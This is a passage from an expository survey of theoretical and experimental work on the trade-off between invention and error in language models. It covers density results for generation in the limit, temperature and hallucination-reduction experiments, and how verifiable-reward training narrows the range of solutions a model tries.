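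Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, also proved an impossibility result without the condition, for a weaker kind of breadth. It requires that, after some point, the examples could stop and the generator could continue alone, with the examples it had seen and everything it produced before and after they stopped together covering the true language. They found a collection of quite simple languages for which no generator can do this. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, for generators whose range eventually stops changing, the impossibility remains even if the generator may omit any finite number of valid strings.

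These results rule out a generator that never errs in the long run and can also produce everything valid. But covering a good share of valid ideas would be enough for an inventive agent, and the standard above fails a generator that misses one valid string in a million.

### Covering a share of the language

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure breadth as a share. Put the strings of the true language *K* in a fixed order *k*₁, *k*₂, … and let *O* be the set of valid strings that the generator produces at any time during the game. The lower density is

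lim inf (*N* → ∞) |*O* ∩ {*k*₁, …, *k*_N}| / *N*.

This is the share of the first *N* strings that the generator is sure to reach, apart from small shortfalls, once *N* is large enough. No generator can guarantee more than one half, even if it knows the true language from the start. The two players take turns, and the adversary can always show the first string that neither has produced, so it gets to half of the strings first. The limit of one half therefore comes from the turn-taking, not from the need to avoid errors. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, note that if the generator produces *C* outputs per example, the limit is *C*/(*C* + 1), which is 90% for nine outputs.

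Their 2025 paper gave a consistent generator with a lower density of at least 1/8 for every countable list of languages. Later that year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this to 1/2, the best possible value. If the adversary shows only a subset of the language that has lower density α, the generator still reaches a lower density of α/2.

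It may seem odd that this is possible when the cautious generator did so badly. The explanation is that consistency forbids infinitely many errors but allows any finite number. In the number game, the following generator makes good use of that allowance:

- When the adversary shows a power of two, produce the smallest unused number in *L*ₘ, which is certain to be valid.
- When the adversary shows a new ordinary number, gamble by producing the smallest number that neither player has used.

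If the true language is *L*₅, the adversary can show only two ordinary numbers, 3 and 5, so the generator gambles at most twice. For *L*₁₀₀ it gambles at most 93 times. If the true language is *L*∞, the adversary must show infinitely many ordinary numbers, and every gamble succeeds. The players then share the ordinary numbers about equally, and the generator reaches a density of one half. The general proof is much harder, because a language in the list that others approximate can itself approximate a larger one, and so on.

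This counts against the claim that broad coverage requires lasting error. The generator has to take risks that a perfectly safe one would avoid, but it can base them on evidence, since each new ordinary number gives it slightly more reason to guess *L*∞.

Kleinberg and Wei also studied generators that must name, at each step, the candidate language they are working from. On some lists of candidates, a consistent generator of this kind can name the whole true language infinitely often only if it also keeps naming languages that cover sparser and sparser parts of it. Its hypothesis therefore never settles, even though its outputs may all be valid.

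The density also depends on the order in which the strings are listed. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) describes this order as specifying which strings count as early or important. For example, if a list of the whole numbers alternated powers of two with other numbers, a generator that produced only powers of two could have a density close to one half.

A good overall share can also hide large gaps. Suppose the adversary shows the numbers from 1,001 to 1,100 in a row. The gambling generator answers with the smallest unused numbers, so it may produce almost nothing in that stretch, and the adversary can repeat this with longer and longer stretches. In their 2026 paper, Kleinberg and Wei require good coverage in every sufficiently large region, since a language model might cover many strings and still neglect certain topics or styles. Under this standard, the guaranteed coverage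 falls to zero for some lists. When strings have several dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, there may be no single best generator, because doing as well as possible for one candidate language can mean doing worse for another. The designer then has to choose which to favour.

### Deadlines bring the errors back

The gambling generator can be very slow because it waits for the adversary to show ordinary numbers. Ganju and colleagues added deadlines to the game, reasoning that simpler or more plausible outputs should come earlier. The *i*-th string of the true language counts towards density only if the generator produces it by step *D*(*i*).

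They proved that on some lists, every consistent generator has a lower density of zero, however generous the deadlines are. The number game shows why. Suppose the deadline for the number *i* is step *i*², and the adversary shows only powers of two for a trillion steps. The true language might be *L*₁, which contains only powers of two, so a consistent generator must at some point stop producing anything else. By the end of the trillion steps, the deadlines for the first million numbers have passed, and the generator has produced at most 20 of them, plus any other numbers it guessed before it stopped. If it guessed many, the adversary waits longer. Then the adversary shows some other numbers and goes back to powers of two for even longer. It eventually shows every number, so the true language is *L*∞, and the generator has repeatedly missed almost all the numbers whose deadlines had passed.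 Later deadlines don't help, because the adversary can wait until those have passed too.

Ganju and colleagues also describe a consistent generator whose coverage reaches one half at infinitely many points in the game, even when the deadline for the *i*-th string is step *i*. However, no consistent generator can keep its coverage up throughout the game.

The remedy is to let the generator keep making errors forever, at a rate that falls to zero. Ganju and colleagues proved that this restores the best possible density of one half, provided that *D*(*i*) grows faster than linearly in *i*. They also showed that the number of errors allowed must roughly keep pace with the number of strings whose deadlines have passed. With deadlines at *i*², about a thousand strings are due after a million steps, so the generator must be allowed about one error per thousand outputs. After a trillion steps, a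 million strings are due, and the allowance has dropped to about one error per million outputs. With deadlines at 10*i*, the number of strings due is always a tenth of the number of steps, so no error rate that falls to zero is high enough.

The generator mostly copies the output of a consistent generator that ignores deadlines, such as Kleinberg and Wei's. At a few random steps, it speculates by picking one of the first *C* candidate languages at random and producing that language's next unused string. It speculates about 10*C* times between consecutive deadlines, so once the true language is among the *C* candidates, about ten of these speculations pick it.

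*C* has to grow so that every candidate gets its turn, but it can grow slowly. If the deadlines are at *i*² and *C* is the natural logarithm of *i*, the generator speculates in about 70 of 2,000 steps (3.5%) around the thousandth deadline, and in about 140 of two million (0.007%) around the millionth.

Ganju and colleagues conclude that hallucination seems to play a fundamental role in exploration. This conclusion is fair within their model, and it is the best theoretical support so far for the argument's third premise, that a system disposed to produce improbable ideas will also make more errors. But the extra error, like regret in the bandit problem, shrinks towards zero as a share of the total.

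Allowing more error doesn't always increase breadth, either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies generators that may err forever at a limited rate. It describes a collection of languages for which a consistent generator exists but always covers a vanishing share of some true language, no matter how much error is permitted. For other collections, meeting even the basic requirement forces a generator to keep erring at a certain rate, which can be anything up to 100%. These collections are all uncountable, so they contain more languages than there are computer programs to describe them. For countable lists without deadlines, a generator can reach even the best possible density without erring forever.

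### From limits to error rates

None of these theorems gives an error rate for an actual language model. The adversary chooses the worst possible order of examples, whereas real training text isn't arranged to mislead. A result about the limit also doesn't restrict the first trillion outputs, so a consistent generator can still make intolerably many errors before it stops making them.

Such an abstract model is useful because its impossibility results don't depend on how a generator works. Kleinberg and Wei place no limit on computing power, so the obstacle is missing information. A larger network trained on the same kind of examples would have the same limitation, although the theorems don't establish how often it would matter in practice.

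Results for random examples are somewhat closer to practice. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, for every countable collection, the chance of an invalid output can fall exponentially with the number of examples if the generator gives up breadth. The rate depends on the distribution the examples come from, so a builder still can't tell from this result how many examples are enough. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) defines hallucination and breadth with explicit error levels, so a generator can be, say, 99% valid and cover 95% of what it should.

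An earlier result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which Kalavasis and colleagues summarise, does put a number on the error. It concerns calibrated models, roughly those whose probabilities for different strings match how often the strings really occur. Under certain assumptions about the facts and the training data,

rate of false output ≥ *R* − miscalibration − 1/√*n*,

where *R* is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data and *n* is the number of training examples. If 5% of the facts appear only once and there are a million examples, a perfectly calibrated model must produce false output at least 4.9% of the time. The formula also shows a way out, since a model can err less by being less well calibrated, for instance by avoiding rare facts. Only experiments can tell how error and invention go together in the models that people use.

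### Learning from invalid examples

So far the generator has received only valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a generator can achieve both consistency and full breadth for every countable collection if it also receives negative examples, which are invalid strings marked as invalid.

Their proof builds on a method of Gold's. Every possible string now eventually appears with a label, valid or invalid, and the learner always guesses the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Suppose *L*₅ is the true language and *L*∞ comes first on the list. The learner starts with *L*∞, which no valid example could rule out. But eventually the number 6 appears, labelled "invalid", which rules out *L*∞ and every *L*ⱼ from *L*₆ onwards. The number 5, labelled "valid", rules out *L*₁ to *L*₄. Only *L*₅ is left, and the generator can now produce all of it without error.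 In general, any language listed before the true one differs from it on some string, and the label on that string rules it out.

Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback, which includes judgments that some of a model's outputs are bad. The support is only partial, because the theorem assumes that every string eventually gets a correct label, whereas people judge a tiny fraction of a model's possible outputs and sometimes judge them wrongly.

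Other work lets the generator query whether particular strings are valid. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang, 2025) showed that with unlimited queries, a generator can succeed on some collections where valid examples alone are not enough. Even a few queries can help when the list of candidate languages is finite. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) shows that a generator with *f* queries needs no more examples than it would for the hardest selection of candidates left after removing *f* languages.

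Questions are especially powerful in the number game. Suppose that before each output, the generator may ask whether one number is in the true language. It asks about the smallest number that neither player has used. If the answer is yes, it produces that number, and if not, it produces an unused power of two. It never makes an error, whichever language is true. If the true language is *L*∞, every answer is yes, so the generator works up through the numbers without waiting for the adversary. It meets deadlines that grow only in proportion to *i*, which no generator with a vanishing error rate could guarantee without questions.

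In the original game, a false string counts as an error as soon as the generator produces it. The generator that asks questions considers just as many doubtful numbers, but it treats each one as a proposal and discards the bad ones before they count. An agent with a checker, such as a proof checker or a test suite, can do the same, and each rejected proposal also gives it a negative example. This depends on getting a correct answer before the agent has to commit. A proof checker can supply that answer, but it isn't available for ideas that the agent can test only by using them for real.

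## Experiments on invention and error in language models

Researchers have studied the link between invention and error in language models in two ways. Some increase a single model's randomness and observe how its answers change. Others compare different models or change how a model arrives at an answer. The two approaches give different results and are easy to confuse.

### Sampling temperature

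A language model gives each candidate for the next word a score, *z*. A program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random. The temperature, *T*, is a number that divides the scores first:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and has only three candidates. Canberra has a score of 4, Sydney 3 and Melbourne 1.

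| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, and lowering it sharpens them until, at zero, the program always takes the candidate with the highest score. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the chance of a wrong answer from 12% to 45%.

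If the sentence is instead "The cat slept on the", and the words "sofa", "bed" and "roof" have the same three scores, the probabilities are the same as before. But every choice is fine, so a high temperature adds variety without adding errors. The formula uses only the scores, so it can't treat the two sentences differently. Changing the temperature also never changes the order of the candidates. If the model wrongly gave Sydney 4 and Canberra 3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the share of right answers from 26% to 12%. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) makes the same point about industrial use: a lower temperature can make answers more alike from run to run, but it can't prevent errors that come from wrong associations in the model's parameters.

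*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tested how temperature affects the stories one model wrote from a fixed prompt. Higher temperatures were associated with slightly more novelty and, more strongly, with incoherence.

### Variety and errors rising together

He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, measured creativity and hallucination on factual questions. They used 600 questions from one collection and 256 from another, each with at least three accepted answers, and four Llama models with 1, 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer determines the output. He and colleagues also read out answers from earlier layers. At each layer they drew 50 answers to every question and computed two scores:

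- hallucination, the share of the 50 answers that were wrong;
- creativity, the number of different correct answers among the 50, after a program had grouped answers with similar meanings.

In experiments by He and colleagues, creativity and hallucination scores both rose when the temperature went from 0.6 to 1.0. Larger models tended to score higher on both, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored highest. The last layers often gave more accurate but less varied answers, so the best balance between creativity and accuracy could be at a much earlier layer, such as layer 8 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers concluded that creativity comes with hallucination.

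Both scores come from the same 50 answers, so each wrong answer leaves one fewer that could be both correct and different. This pushes the scores in opposite directions, so it can't explain why they rose together. Flattened probabilities can. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model gives the usual correct answer 90% of the time, two rarer correct answers 3% and 2% of the time, and a wrong answer 5% of the time. Fifty draws will contain 2.4 different correct answers on average. If each answer is a single word, the formula gives 1.2 different correct answers and an error rate of 0.8% at temperature 0.6. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 therefore increases both scores without changing what the model has learned.

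The result about size is weaker because the comparison can't separate size from age. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and belong to three generations, and the largest is from the oldest generation. He and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models and that finding several accepted answers to a factual question is a narrow kind of creativity.

### Different ways of reducing errors

If invention and error trade against each other at a fixed rate, every method that reduces hallucination should reduce creativity too. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected roughly this when they tested three such methods:

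- Chain of Verification (CoVe) has the model draft an answer, write questions that would check the draft, answer them and then revise.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) subtracts an early layer's scores for the next word from the last layer's, which favours words that gain support as the text passes through the model.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

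The experiments used five Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models solved programming problems under a growing list of banned techniques, and three of them also wrote stories under up to 39 constraints. Divergent creativity, the ability to produce many different ideas, was measured in programs by the share of a solution's techniques that appeared in none of about 30 human solutions, and in stories by the variety of word sequences. The table gives changes relative to each model's score without the method.

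| Method | Divergent creativity, programs | Divergent creativity, stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | up to +12.5%, but −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | about +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | mostly −0.5% to −2.5% | about −2% to −8% |
| RAG | −5% to +3%, with no clear direction | not tested |

Convergent creativity, the ability to find one fitting answer, hardly changed. The measure for programs was the share that passed every test and avoided the banned techniques. The measure for stories combined coherence with the share of constraints met.

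If removing errors always reduced invention at a fixed rate, the three methods could differ only in how much they reduced it, but CoVe increased it while DoLa decreased it. CoVe does need several rounds of generation for every answer. The finding has two weaknesses. Banerjee and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that the methods reduce hallucination and did not report how many errors each one removed on these tasks, so nobody can calculate a rate from their results. Their measure for programs also counts unusual techniques in programs that don't work. Some of CoVe's gain could come from such programs, although the share of correct ones did not noticeably fall.

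DoLa may reduce creativity because it subtracts an early layer. Banerjee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its solution would be creative, and early layers predicted this best. When they amplified the five layers most closely linked to creativity and suppressed the five least linked, divergent creativity rose without a loss of convergent creativity. The classifiers had to be trained separately for each model, and the explanation is still a hypothesis. If it is right, builders could avoid the loss of creativity by reducing errors another way.

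### The claim of a shared mechanism

The strongest theoretical statement of the conflict comes from Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They argue that a model can be original only by giving some probability to continuations that its training data do not contain, and that fabrications come from the same place. They express the conflict as a budget,

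*A* + α*C* = κ,

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is creativity, α is the weight of creativity and κ is the model's total capacity. With κ fixed, each unit of added creativity costs α units of accuracy.

The equation is an assumption, so deriving a trade-off from it is not evidence that the equation is correct. It also assumes that a model already uses all its capacity. A badly set up model could improve in both accuracy and creativity, which may be what happens when CoVe makes it check a hasty first answer. Even if the equation is correct, a more capable model could be both more accurate and more creative than another, because κ can differ between models.

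The verbal argument is stronger. Flattening the probabilities lets in both unusual truths and unusual falsehoods, as the Llama results suggest. But a continuation can be correct even if it is absent from the training data. Mohsin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model may be uncertain about the next word. It may lack knowledge, as with the capital of Australia, or several continuations may be equally good, as with the sleeping cat. They accept that in the second case wide sampling adds variety without making the output less correct. Their concern is that models have no explicit way to distinguish the two cases, so one temperature has to serve for both. That is a problem with temperature, but CoVe's results suggest that there are other ways to get variety.

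### Tests on newer models

On recent models, temperature seems to have little effect on factual accuracy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions with four open models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. The share of questions with complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. *HalluHard* (2026) also found a negligible effect on hallucination. It notes that users can't set the temperature for the GPT models it tested, and that Google advises leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning.

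Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on questions about supplied documents, including questions about people or things that the documents never mention. Accuracy typically differed by about 2 percentage points between a given model's best and worst temperatures, and by 72 points between the best and worst models. Temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Roig, who works at the software company Kamiwaza AI, stresses that fabrication was lowest at one of the three higher temperatures in 53% of the combinations. This result still slightly favours temperature 0, which would have come first only about a quarter of the time if temperature made no difference. A clearer drawback of temperature 0 was endless repetition, which affected 2.59% of GLM 4.7's answers on documents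 of 200,000 tokens, compared with 0.05% at temperature 1.

However, *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, though less in larger models. The test used only questions the model had already answered correctly, so changing an answer could introduce a mistake but never correct one.

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of invention and error together. It gave 79 models the same 80 prompts and scored each output for both. One prompt supplied facts for a story: Priya remembers left and right by touch, and the marble floor has raised cracks. A model had her feel her way out by using the cracks as a map, which counts as imagination because the idea is new but uses only what the facts contain. Another prompt said that Otto identifies coins by their weight.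 A model had him recognise from the weight which market stall the coins came from, which counts as hallucination because nothing in the facts supports it.

Models that scored higher on imagination scored lower on hallucination, with a correlation of −0.41. The link was negative for all 55 prompts with enough variation to test. Tang and colleagues also compared specific kinds of imagination with specific kinds of hallucination, and 22 of the 23 links that survived their statistical controls were negative. They call imagination the "antidote" to hallucination, but this is too strong for a correlation, and there are reasons to expect a weaker one:

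- An output loses imagination points if the prompt doesn't support it, so some of the negative link comes from the scoring.
- After a correction for general ability, the overall correlation shrinks to −0.09. The correction may remove too much, because for some models the measure of ability consists of other imagination scores.
- Human ratings of the same outputs give a correlation of only −0.14.

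Even a correlation near zero is evidence against the view that more imaginative models must be less trustworthy. In a separate check on 43 of the models, the correlation was −0.33 at temperature 0.85 and −0.72 at temperature 0, so random sampling does not seem to cause the negative correlation. Because these figures compare different models at one setting, a builder can't use them to predict the effect of raising a particular model's temperature, which is what the Llama experiment measured.

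*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish et al., 2025) also compares models, and its latest version includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Among 35 models, those that found more original connections between unrelated things also tended to produce valid results more often when merging two unrelated concepts into one (*r* = 0.48). Here too, the scoring contributes to the correlation, because an invalid connection gets zero for originality.

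### Moving along a trade-off, or past it

These results are consistent with each other if we distinguish between changing a model's output while its abilities stay fixed and improving its abilities. In the first case, the model can produce more unusual output, but more of its output is also bad. In the second, it can produce better output that is at least as unusual.

The trade-off at fixed ability also appears among a model's individual answers. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), models suggested alternative uses for everyday objects, and the more original suggestions got lower usefulness ratings (*r* = −0.49). Adjusting the models' weights to favour original answers lowered usefulness further. A combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness rose by 15%, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

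Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how changes to a language model affect the originality and quality of its output. They measured originality as the share of word sequences absent from the training data, which they could check because they used the open models OLMo and Pythia. Another language model rated quality. Raising OLMo's temperature from 0.5 to 2 increased originality and lowered quality. On practical problems, such as improvising a tool, enlarging the model from 1 to 7 billion parameters raised quality from 0.28 to 0.46, while the originality of its five-word sequences stayed at about 0.5. Further training on instructions and preferences raised both scores. On single lines of poetry, for example, quality rose from 0.39 to 0.62 and originality from 0.41 to 0.71.

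These models are old and small, and new word sequences are a poor sign of new ideas. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), about 91% of the expressions with the most unusual word sequences were not judged creative by expert writers. The evidence that quality improved at the same level of originality is therefore more convincing than the evidence that originality rose.

More capable models do not always improve at both invention and reliability. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) asked models for words that were far apart in meaning but still fitted a cue. Basic models gave the most novel but least fitting words. Advanced models balanced the two, so they may have gained some of their advantage in fit by giving up novelty. In the programming tests of *CreativeBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro improved at combining familiar ideas but got slightly worse at departing from standard solutions. The paper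 suggests that larger models become better at connecting distant fields, but that leaving a dominant pattern still requires steps to which the model assigns low probability.

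## How training for correct answers narrows what a model tries

One possible reason capable models keep to standard solutions is how developers train them. When a program can check answers, as with sums or code that has tests, developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce the attempts that pass. This training has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but it also tends to reduce the number of different approaches they try. An agent that retrains itself on its own checked successes uses much the same procedure, so it could also lose variety.

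### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check instead of a person's opinion. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight, with the usual random sampling.
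2. A program gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The program turns each reward into an "advantage", (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, calculated over the group.
4. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time gets no correct answers in 43% of groups of eight, and a model that solves it 1% of the time gets none in 92% of them.

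*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model most needs new ways of reasoning for these unsolved problems, yet it has no successful examples to learn from. It argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can extend a model's reasoning further than standard training does.

### Success over many attempts

A measure called pass@k shows what this training gains and loses. It is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, then

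pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a base model (the model before RLVR) solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The trained model is more reliable, because its error rate has fallen from 90% to 55%. It is also less exploratory, because it never solves the second problem, however many times it tries. With seven or more attempts per problem, the base model has a better chance of success on average across the two problems. The trained model's score on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure rises from 0.64 to 0.82, but only because it now fails the second problem every time.

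The trained model is better for someone who reads only one answer, but the base model is better for an agent that can make fifty attempts and has a good checker to pick out the correct answer.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. During one training run, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

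A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems. On a harder competition set, it did so for five of the six problems they could judge. Luck hardly matters in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

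They also found that the base models already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that RLVR helped the models find solutions within their existing range more quickly but did not extend that range. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend it.

Comparing the models' range is only useful at numbers of attempts that are practical to run, because with astronomically many attempts even random typing would solve everything. The models were also small, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, or training an agent through many turns of interaction with an environment, might produce new abilities. Their result describes the training methods of 2025 and doesn't set a limit for reinforcement learning in general.

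Later work confirmed this narrowing but found that it depends on the training problems. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained three models with GRPO on easy word problems. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the trained model solved fewer problems than its base model, both with 16 attempts per problem and with 32. When they trained another model on harder problems, these losses were less common.

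### Why a lost approach seldom returns

The reward does not favour one correct method over another, so it is not obvious why any should disappear. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) note in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* that the best possible solution under this penalty keeps the base model's ratio between equally rewarded answers. If the base model uses algebra three times as often as geometry, and both work, an ideally trained model would do the same.

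Li and colleagues traced the loss to the small number of answers in each group. They simulated a model with 300 possible answers, including two sets that represented two correct methods. Even when both methods started out equally likely, one appeared more often in a group by chance. The update made that method more likely, so it appeared more often in the next group too. Smaller groups generally made the imbalance worse.

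In 832 of 900 runs, some of which gave one method a head start, a method became so rare that the average group contained fewer than one example of it. Only 2.6% of these runs recovered within the next 200 updates. As in a bandit problem, the learner gets no more data about an option it has stopped using.

Penalising wrong answers can also narrow what a model tries. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes where a mistake's probability goes when training penalises it. Suppose that at some step a model has a 70% chance of taking its favourite route, a 28% chance of making a mistake and a 2% chance of taking another valid route. The penalty lowers the mistake's score and raises the other two scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the favourite's score rises 35 times as much as the rare route's. The mistake becomes less likely, but most of the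 freed probability goes to the route the model already preferred.

In both accounts, the training procedure causes the loss of variety. A developer with enough computing power to use very large groups could slow that loss, so part of the conflict between accuracy and variety comes from limited computing power.

### Variety among wrong answers

Researchers often monitor this loss through entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

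*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that chooses evenly among eight answers has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy often falls steeply during RLVR, a drop that researchers call entropy collapse. Some training methods add a reward for entropy to prevent this.

Total entropy is a poor guide to useful exploration because it also counts varied mistakes. Compare two models on one problem:

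- Model A gives a single correct answer 50% of the time and fifty different wrong answers 1% of the time each.
- Model B gives five different correct answers 18% of the time each and one wrong answer 10% of the time.

Model A has an entropy of 3.82 bits and Model B only 2.56, although B makes fewer mistakes and knows five correct answers instead of one. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the total into three parts:

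*H* = *h*(*p*) + *p H*(correct) + (1 − *p*) *H*(wrong).

Here *p* is the share of correct answers, *h*(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct, and the other two terms measure the variety within the correct and the wrong answers. For Model A, the three terms are 1, 0 and 2.82 bits, so nearly three quarters of its entropy comes from variety among wrong answers. For Model B, they are 0.47, 2.09 and 0 bits.

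Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six versions of RLVR and tracked the average entropy per token, which training programs normally record. Entropy was higher on failed attempts than on successful ones in all twelve trained models, but it did not predict which model would be most accurate. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 77.2% for the best of the six methods.

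A fall in entropy can therefore mean only that a model has stopped making many different mistakes. But Yu and colleagues also sorted the correct solutions by approach, and the range of approaches had shrunk in every trained model for which they had enough data. They ran each training method only once per model size, so the differences between training methods may be partly chance. Chance is less likely to explain why the range shrank in all of these models.

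Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose a measure that leaves out the wrong answers. Effective entropy is

*H*(effective) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over correct answers only.

Effective entropy is 0.50 bits for Model A and 2.23 for Model B, matching the intuition that B has more useful variety. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a pure measure of variety, because it also depends on how often the model is right. For example, if a model has two correct answers and the probability of each rises from 10% to 35%, effective entropy rises from 0.66 to 1.06 bits, even though there are still only two correct answers.

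Fu and colleagues' training method, VEPO, adds effective entropy to GRPO's objective. This further reinforces correct answers, especially those the model rarely produces. Across six mathematics benchmarks, models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters became more accurate on average than with GRPO alone. Success within 32 attempts improved on some benchmarks but not others. To test variety more directly, Fu and colleagues compared equal numbers of correct solutions from each model on problems both had solved. The VEPO model's solutions used more distinct strategies.

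### Bringing lost approaches back

VEPO can reinforce a rare correct answer only when the model happens to produce it during training. Replay avoids this limitation by storing correct answers before training begins. In Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), a method from Li and colleagues, the base model first writes 128 answers to each training problem. TAR then discards the wrong answers and keeps a few correct ones that differ as much as possible in meaning.

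During training, TAR trains the model on a stored answer again only if that answer has become less probable than it was under the base model. It concentrates on the words whose probability has fallen most. TAR limits this extra training because constant training on the stored answers would teach the model to copy a small collection.

Li and colleagues tested TAR on a model with half a billion parameters. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

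| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with TAR | 24.9% | 46.9% |

On average, TAR kept the full gain in single-attempt accuracy and modestly increased the gain over eight attempts. It did worse than plain GRPO on a set of school-level problems, scoring 50.7% with one attempt compared with 52.7%. The result is still further evidence that accuracy and variety don't trade off at a fixed rate.

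Encouraging variety can also sharply reduce accuracy. Another method in the same comparison tried to increase diversity using only the answers that the model produced during training. It reduced pass@1 to 5.3%, far below the untrained model's score, but on a model three times as large it scored slightly above GRPO.

Replay preserves only what the base model could already do. So does the method Wang and colleagues propose, which responds to a mistake by shifting probability towards the base model's eight most likely next tokens. They report that it improves single-attempt accuracy by up to 6% over the usual penalty and recovers 1.5–3.3% of the many-attempt success that standard training loses.

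Ba and colleagues tried a different training procedure, evolution strategies, which explores by changing the model itself. Each step makes 32 randomly altered copies of the weights, scores each copy on the training problems and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. On average, this raised the success rate above the base model's at 1, 16 and 32 attempts. GRPO still gave the larger gain at one attempt, so a developer who chose evolution strategies would give up some single-attempt accuracy for wider coverage. Ba and colleagues also tried running the two procedures one after the other.

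### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using several models may not make up for one model's narrow range, because different models give similar answers. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A similarity near 1 between two embeddings means that the answers are almost the same.

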